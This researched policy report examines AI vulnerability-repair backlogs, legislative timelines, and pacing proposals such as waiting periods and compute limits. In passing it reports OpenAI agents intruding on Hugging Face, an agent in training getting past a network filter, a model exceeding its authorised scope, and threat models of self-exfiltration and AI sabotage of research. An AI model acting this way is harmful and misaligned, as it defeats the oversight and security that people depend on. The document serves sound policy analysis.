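Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later expanded to about 150 more organisations.

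Repairs have been much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows the status of the high- and critical-severity flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People check the report | 1,752 |
| They confirm that the flaw is real | 1,587 |
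| They confirm that it is serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers repair it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers asked for them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known repairs across all severities. Anthropic expected many more repairs within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and maintainers make some repairs without announcing them.

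*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a critical review on a security company's blog, reports that the dashboard showed 421 repairs by September. Anthropic's more detailed ledger listed only 202. Even on the higher count, maintainers had repaired only about 22 flaws a week since May. At that pace, repairing the roughly 1,900 reported flaws that remained would take about 20 months, about three times the longest lag AISI measured in 2026. Companies that repair their own code can be much faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

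The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity looked at the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them serious while the maintainers rated 51.3% serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check.

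A software patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos Preview worked from published patches. It produced its first demonstration of a Windows flaw within 31 minutes and built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Organisations often need far longer to install a patch, because they have to test it and may have to shut systems down. If a company takes 14 days and attackers take 6 hours, the company is exposed for 13 days and 18 hours. An instant attack would add only 6 hours, so the company's exposure now depends almost entirely on how fast it installs patches.

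In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than seven months earlier. The tests differed, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, but defenders can no longer count on a head start against this kind of attack.

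### Harms that need no wide release

The buffer helps only if the danger comes from other people getting the capability. If the developer's own AI agents caused the blackout in month 24, keeping the capability from outsiders until month 30 would not have prevented it. Toner therefore limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The buffer also disappears if a developer releases a model without noticing a dangerous ability, because attackers may then discover that ability as soon as defenders do.

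*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI agents could rapidly improve AI with little human help, a possibility it describes as speculative. It warns of "adaptation lag", in which safeguards and rules fall behind quickly changing capabilities. At the time, the British and American government institutes assessed models only before their release outside the company, so internal progress could surprise governments. Lawfare raises a similar objection to American proposals for government review that focus on public deployment.

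Clymer and colleagues' other concern is that models could spread through theft, or through AI agents that copy themselves out of the company. The buffer ends for a thief as soon as the model is stolen. If the stolen model can do AI research, it could also keep improving without a skilled human team, so one that seemed fairly harmless when stolen might become dangerous months later.

Some researchers recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from internal models, and set up security that can withstand both well-funded thieves and the models themselves. They estimate that most such safety practices take over two years to prepare, so developers would have to begin long before they had a model that needed them.

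### Slow adoption and fast misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society has much more time than these lags suggest. Before a new AI method has large effects, it has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through important sectors, particularly where mistakes can kill people.

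Early adoption looks much faster than that. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That was nearly double the share who used personal computers three years after PCs appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of this use was light, amounting to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

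Later figures for work give them some support. By late 2025, 21% of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. At five points a year, that share would reach half in about 2031, and using AI for some tasks is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it. AI companies are an important exception. Anthropic's staff have changed how they work within a couple of years, and their work helps determine how fast AI improves.

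Misuse can spread much faster than ordinary adoption. A hospital has to test an AI tool, connect it to patient records, train its staff and answer for any mistakes. A criminal gang can use a tool that works only some of the time, and one successful gang can do great harm even if a hundred others never try. Adoption surveys describe typical users, so they may not show how soon the first serious misuse will occur, which depends on the quickest and most determined users.

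Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to stop attackers. Like Toner, they favour defences that work whether or not an attacker has AI, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails. Open-weight models can also help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But defenders have to adopt these tools too, and a hospital that takes years to introduce AI for diagnosis may be just as slow to install a system that detects intruders.

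## How long institutions take to respond

In the power-station example, 18 months pass between the testers' discovery and the day the law takes effect. Real responses have taken from a few days to more than two decades. The time depends a lot on how many steps a government had completed before the danger appeared.

### The stages of a response

A public response can involve seven stages, some of which overlap.

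| Stage | What has to happen | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Officials and legislators accept that the risk is real | Conflicting evidence, few people able to judge it |
| Agreement to act | Enough people with power want a new rule | Elections, lobbying, fear of falling behind other countries |
| Drafting | Officials or legislators write the text | Definitions, consultation |
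| Adoption | The legislature debates, amends and votes | Committees, second chambers, vetoes |
| Entry into force | The rule becomes binding | Notice, so that companies can prepare |
| Technical standards | Experts turn general duties into tests and procedures | Reaching consensus |
| Enforcement | A regulator checks compliance and punishes breaches | Hiring, investigations, appeals |

Suppose that in the example, agreement takes 3 months, drafting 4 and adoption 5. The last 6 months are a notice period for the companies, during which the regulator writes standards and hires inspectors. If officials had a draft ready when the testers reported, the law would come into force after 14 months, in month 24, just in time. Writing the standards twice as fast would not bring that date forward, because the companies would still have six months' notice.

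Much of the slowness is deliberate. When the European Commission proposes a law, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that the matter should be handled nationally. American federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones, and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. These steps help officials find mistakes and give the people who must obey the rule a chance to influence it.

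Appeals can take the longest. The European Commission began investigating Google's shopping search in November 2010, fined the company in June 2017, and won the last appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began. Google still had to change its search results in 2017, so the appeals delayed the final ruling on whether the order was lawful far more than they delayed compliance.

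### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act was the first comprehensive law on AI. The Commission published a white paper on AI 14 months before it proposed the law.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | 26 |
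| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | 32 |
| May 2024 | Governments give final approval | 37 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin | 87 |

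OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before EU governments settled their position on the AI Act. Legislators then had to revise a text intended for uses such as facial recognition to cover general-purpose models as well, according to The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the law, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

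The high-risk duties cover AI used in decisions such as whom to hire. Companies will have had 40 months to prepare for most of them, one month longer than the law took to go from proposal to entry into force. The EU postponed the original deadline of August 2026 by 16 months, long enough for an ability that doubles every 4 months to grow 16-fold. The postponement needed a new law, which took eight months and came into force six days before the old deadline.

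Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the law, so companies had little to work from until the standards existed. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025. The draft standard for quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment only in October 2025, 29 months after the request. The standards bodies then decided to skip a final vote on such drafts if national members approved them at the comment stage. Even without a legislature involved, a standard usually takes about three years, according to the International Organization for Standardization, because experts from many countries and companies have to agree on it.

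A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models took about nine months. Nearly 1,000 participants began work on it in September 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, ten weeks late and only 23 days before the duties it explains began.

Enforcement also faces delays. The Indian Express reports that the EU appointed a 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, and that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the EU's AI Act who left the Commission in 2024, said of the law's makers, "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later".

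Writing narrower rules for one technology at a time is quicker. Timcke (2026), in *Five AI reforms South Africa should prioritise now*, prefers China's approach, which covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. He argues that each set of rules was specific enough to enforce, and that the staff who worked on one could use their experience on the next. China published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. However, part of that speed came from having no opposition able to block the rules, which Chinese regulators issued under existing laws without needing a vote in an elected parliament.

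### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California needed two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. In July, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report's advice. The legislature passed SB 53 in September, Newsom signed it 16 days later, and it came into force in January 2026. The whole process took 23 months, but the stage after the July rewrite took less than six because the earlier work had settled many of the arguments.

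New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months after its introduction, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Before she signed, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reported that she wanted to replace the bill's text with California's wording. Illinois had passed its own bill, SB 315, by early June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that it requires outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

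Some state laws never reach the later stages. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, so the original duties never applied. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. In Utah, a Republican bill on frontier AI cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter.

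State legislatures are nevertheless very active. According to an industry count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine.

### Older cases

Governments have taken very different amounts of time to respond to earlier technological dangers.

| Danger | Warning | Response | Time |
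|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974: scientists publish a letter about the risks of combining genes from different organisms | June 1976: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues safety rules | 23 months |
| Damage to the ozone layer | June 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their theory that CFC gases destroy ozone | September 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
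| Spread of nuclear weapons | July 1945: the United States tests the first bomb | March 1970: the Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force | Almost 25 years |

The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA also asked their colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better. Researchers largely complied, so people were less exposed during the 23-month delay than they would have been without a pause. The field was small, and the NIH didn't need a new law because it could attach rules to its research grants, but this meant the rules didn't bind private companies. In 1977, Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

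Some governments acted to protect the ozone layer well before the Montreal Protocol. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978. International agreement came much later, partly because producers disputed the science and had no good substitutes for other uses. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments had agreed on a framework treaty two months before that report, and they signed the Protocol 28 months after it. The Protocol entered into force in 1989, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until about 2066.

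The first American proposal for international control of atomic energy, in 1946, failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections and about which side would give up its advantage first. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

Nuclear diplomacy could also be fast. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it took effect that October. They had been discussing a ban for years, and the Americans and British had already proposed a similar draft. They reached a deal by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to verify compliance, and those tests continued for decades.

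If an AI ability doubled every four months, it would grow more than 50-fold in the 23 months that the DNA rules took. So the recombinant DNA case is encouraging for AI only if developers also pause or the first rules come much sooner.

### Emergency laws

Legislatures can pass laws within days when they regard the alternative as intolerable.

| Law | Time to enactment | What was ready | What went wrong |
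|---|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | 1 day from introduction | A draft by Treasury officials | The House debated it for 40 minutes, without printed copies |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days from the failure of Lehman Brothers | A three-page Treasury plan | The Treasury soon dropped the plan's main idea, buying bad mortgage assets |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 6 days from introduction | A draft bill for an influenza pandemic | In the first official review, all 44 criminal charges under the Act proved wrong |
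| US CARES Act, 2020 | 16 days from the declaration of a pandemic | Existing loan programmes | An inspector general estimated that over $200 billion in pandemic loans might be fraudulent |

In each case, anyone could see the crisis, because depositors were queuing outside banks or hospitals were filling up. When the House rejected the first version of the 2008 rescue, share prices had one of their largest falls in history that afternoon, and the House approved a revised version four days later.

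Governments often acted even faster when they used existing powers. President Franklin Roosevelt used a 1917 wartime statute to close every American bank three days before Congress passed the 1933 law. In England, ministers imposed the first Covid lockdown under a 1984 public health law, without waiting for a vote in Parliament. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used EU privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The regulator was able to act four months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, but only because the problem involved personal data.

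Acting quickly caused problems in every case. The 2008 law contained unrelated tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows. The estimate of $200 billion in fraud is disputed, but even the figure from the agency that ran the loans, $36 billion in likely fraud, is large. Legislators can limit the damage by giving an emergency law an end date. Most of the Coronavirus Act, for example, expired after two years.

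AI laws that take effect quickly can still be blocked in court. In September 2024, California banned certain deceptive AI-generated election material, and the ban took effect as soon as Governor Newsom signed it. A federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later, finding that it probably violated freedom of speech.

Congress sometimes hurries without an emergency. In November 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for an energy permitting bill, and the House approved it on 1 December. Opponents quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) complained that the Senate had skipped the usual committee hearings and reports. They said supporters wanted to finish before the new Congress took office in January. A political deadline, like a crisis, can apparently make Congress act faster and with less scrutiny.

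### The United States in late 2026

At least two members of Congress were quick to recognize the problem and draft legislation. In April 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. The same day, she crossed the House floor to speak to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. In June, they published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

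Agreement has taken much longer. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some members told Trahan that they wanted to wait until after the November elections to deal with such a technical subject, according to The Indian Express. In June, Transformer had reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the elections, and that Republican leaders also had doubts. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) found little prospect of action beyond a weak measure on electricity costs, even after the summer's intrusions by AI agents.

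After the November 2026 election, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even if all the Democrats agreed, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that 60 Senate votes can be found but that overriding a veto would be very hard. He recommends starting with measures that both parties already like, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, doubt that the Democrats will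 stay united, because candidates with very different views won.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a law before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January lapses, and supporters have to reintroduce it.

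The executive branch moved faster by asking companies for promises. On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The administration's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

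If the companies meet those dates, the auditors will be in place five and a half months after the disclosure, far sooner than under any federal bill. But no law requires the companies to comply, and hiring enough auditors could be difficult. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills and that training more may take longer than many expect.

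On 18 November, California published proposals for stronger safety rules, including emergency shutdown orders. The state's next governor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on them from January. California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to a 20 November headline in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). A lawsuit under existing law therefore began about four months after the attack, although a judgment could take years.

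### Europe, Britain and China

The EU already had a law, the AI Act, but the July attack largely fell outside it. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so The Indian Express describes the case as a murky area for enforcement. In September, commissioners discussed whether to tighten the rules but reached no final conclusion. The trade publication Forkast reports that the EU has used its existing powers to request information from over 30 AI companies.

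Britain's AISI tests frontier models, but no British law requires developers to make them safe. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for the most powerful models, and more than two years later it hasn't enacted any. Darren Jones, who worked on AI policy under former prime minister Keir Starmer, told The New York Times that "governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months" (reprinted in The Indian Express).

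China has regulated AI, especially to censor chatbots, while continuing to develop it quickly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in September without agreeing on safety protocols. The Straits Times' *While You Were Sleeping* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement doesn't limit how either country develops frontier models. Hashim, in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, thinks a broader agreement is possible, because neither government wants certain capabilities to spread widely.

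### Reasons for opposing new rules

Trump argues that heavy regulation would slow innovation and give foreign rivals the advantage. European leaders have a similar worry. Emmanuel Macron said in 2025 that Europe could have the best regulations in the world and still regulate nothing if all the leading companies were American or Chinese. The argument has some force when one country regulates alone, but less when all the main competitors adopt the same rules.

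Technology companies object mainly to different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He says small businesses would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates, using its own assumptions, that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

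The original House draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, replied, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If abilities double every four months, they double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. A national rule that replaced state laws would save companies trouble now but leave only Congress able to correct it. Trahan's revised bill would let stronger state laws stand.

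Others fear bad rules more than regulation itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to start with transparency laws, so that legislators can use the information to write stricter rules later, and he warns that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this step-by-step approach is too slow if powerful AI is only one or two years away, as Amodei believes. Government's lack of expertise makes the disagreement harder to resolve. In November, when the US National Governors Association published principles for AI regulation, four governors acknowledged that government doesn't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it.

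### Whether law can be fast enough

After METR's November study of Anthropic, some people in the AI safety community gave up on legislation. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), they reasoned that full recursive self-improvement may arrive as soon as the summer of 2027, before any legislature can act. The paper quotes Paul Christiano, who gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

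Hashim and his co-authors call that conclusion premature. They concede that a federal law within months is unlikely. The White House can act quickly, but they don't trust it to act responsibly. They place most hope in the states, especially California. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can move. She says that if those who dismiss legislation were right, they would have to persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which she considers a terrible plan.

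In August 2025, California's legislature took four days to introduce and pass a plan to redraw the state's congressional districts, and Governor Newsom signed it the day it passed. But ordinary California laws take effect on 1 January, after a waiting period of at least 90 days. A law signed in March 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to make it effective immediately.

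The table estimates when different kinds of law would take effect if legislators began work in January 2027. The first two rows assume that California takes just under three months to go from text to signature, as it did with the July 2025 version of SB 53. The rows for the SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal bills, assume that the president signs it at the end of June 2027.

| Route | In effect |
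|---|---|
| California, with a two-thirds vote | Late March 2027 |
| California, without one | January 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Summer 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act, most other measures | End of 2028 |
| A law as slow as New York's | November 2028 |
| A law as slow as the EU AI Act | April 2030 |

Only two of these six dates fall before the end of summer 2027, and both depend on political support that doesn't yet exist. The SAFE AI Act delays most of its measures by 18 months, which is the Act's biggest problem according to the newsletter.

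The claim that law cannot be in time therefore seems true only of comprehensive legislation. A short statute could give an existing official the power to stop something specific within weeks. A statute that requires new standards, trained auditors and a new agency can't work properly that soon, however quickly the legislature votes. California's proposals could supply a ready draft, but the result would still be a state law. Since December 2025, a federal task force has had the job of challenging state AI laws in court, and a judge could suspend this one as quickly as one suspended the 2024 election law.

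The emergency laws also followed a crisis that nearly everyone could see, which AI policy still lacks. The statistician Nate Silver, also quoted in the newsletter, predicts with medium confidence that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would change opinion very rapidly. Governments that wait for such a disruption would be accepting the harm it causes, and they might write a worse law because they were in a hurry.

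The opposite risk is acting hastily on a forecast that proves wrong. In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that he expected powerful AI soon but worried about backing policies that make sense only if it comes soon. Until then, he had supported measures that would be useful either way. Preparing a draft, training auditors and hiring technical staff are such measures, because they shorten the response whenever the danger comes.

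Uncertainty about when AI research will be automated also weakens the case for abandoning slower laws. Measures that took effect at the end of 2028 would come too late if the earliest forecasts are right, but more than a year early if the later ones are.

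## Ways to gain time

People can gain time by slowing the technology, noticing the danger sooner, or acting faster once they notice it. In the power-station example, any of these would be enough if it saved four months. Most of the recent debate is about slowing, or "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up.

### Amodei's two essays

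In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) writes that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His view changed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

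The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that limits agreed between competitors could break competition law, so the companies would need an exemption from the US government.

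On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" and called for a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five elements, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
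- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and officials can block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- A much more capable new model may not help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend.
- Officials can stop a company from training or releasing models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

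The waiting period is the most original of these. It would keep each new model from immediately starting work on the next, so that people have time to study the new model first. Safety research would be exempt. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### What a waiting period can achieve

Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which starts when training ends. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a model may do safety and security research during the wait if the company has found it safe to use internally. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

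Suppose a new model needs 60 days to help build its successor. If no work on the successor could start until the wait was over, each generation would take longer by a factor of

(cycle + wait) / cycle

With a 14-day wait, that is 74 ÷ 60, or 1.23. This is the most that a wait can slow development.

| Wait | 60-day cycle | 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.23 | 1.47 |
| 60 days | 2 | 3 |
| 90 days | 2.5 | 4 |

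A fixed wait matters more as the cycle gets shorter, so it would most affect a company whose AI research was accelerating.

The real effect is smaller because staff keep working on the successor with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the previous one did, work that takes 60 days with the new model would take 75 with the previous one. During a 14-day wait, staff complete 14 of those 75 days of work. The remaining 61 take 49 days with the new model, so the successor is ready after 63 days, about 5% late instead of 23%. With a 90-day wait, staff would finish the successor in 75 days using the previous model, before they were allowed to use the new one. The delay would then be 25%, far below the upper bound of 150%.

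In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay two milestones.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. In the power-station example, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would roughly close the four-month gap, but a delay of 4 weeks would not. The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many modest improvements. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

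### Delays and pauses at the companies

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. According to Diario TI, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and plans to move over 100 more. It also set up tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is also reviewing the data and exercises it uses for training.

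Delaying a training run by six weeks takes up about a third of the recent doubling time, but Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the training run can use what researchers learn from it. The delay is valuable mainly for the safety work done during it.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. It also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

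Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so it can first get better at detecting misuse. Such a pause gives defenders more time before outsiders get the new abilities, but it doesn't slow research inside the company.

OpenAI paused work on its models after two incidents. After tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning until 28 August while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and tightened their network access. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within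 days that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI didn't say in advance how long the September pause would last. By late November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (mentioned in thezvi's *AI #196*), so at least part of the pause had ended within two months. These examples show that a company can stop within days of an incident, much faster than a legislature can act, and can start again whenever it chooses.

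### Limits on research computing

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for the US government, which they call tentative:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could, for example, have to use all their computing power to run models for customers.
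2. Minimum shares of computing power for harmless uses. The example is at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research.
3. A minimum age, perhaps nine months, for any model that helps with AI research.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge.

The second option leaves at most 5% for all other work, including research that makes models more capable. A company might label capability research as safety research, so it would have to publish the code and results of everything it counts toward the 25%, with few exceptions. Auditors could then check whether the work was published instead of judging its purpose. The government would measure the models' abilities, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast.

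The third option's nine-month minimum age works like Amodei's waiting period, but it is three times as long as his upper figure. The minimum age would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit its own aims.

Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if governments could carry it out well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, and the choice of limit matters a great deal. Their example limit of 1% existential risk per month would allow a single company about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

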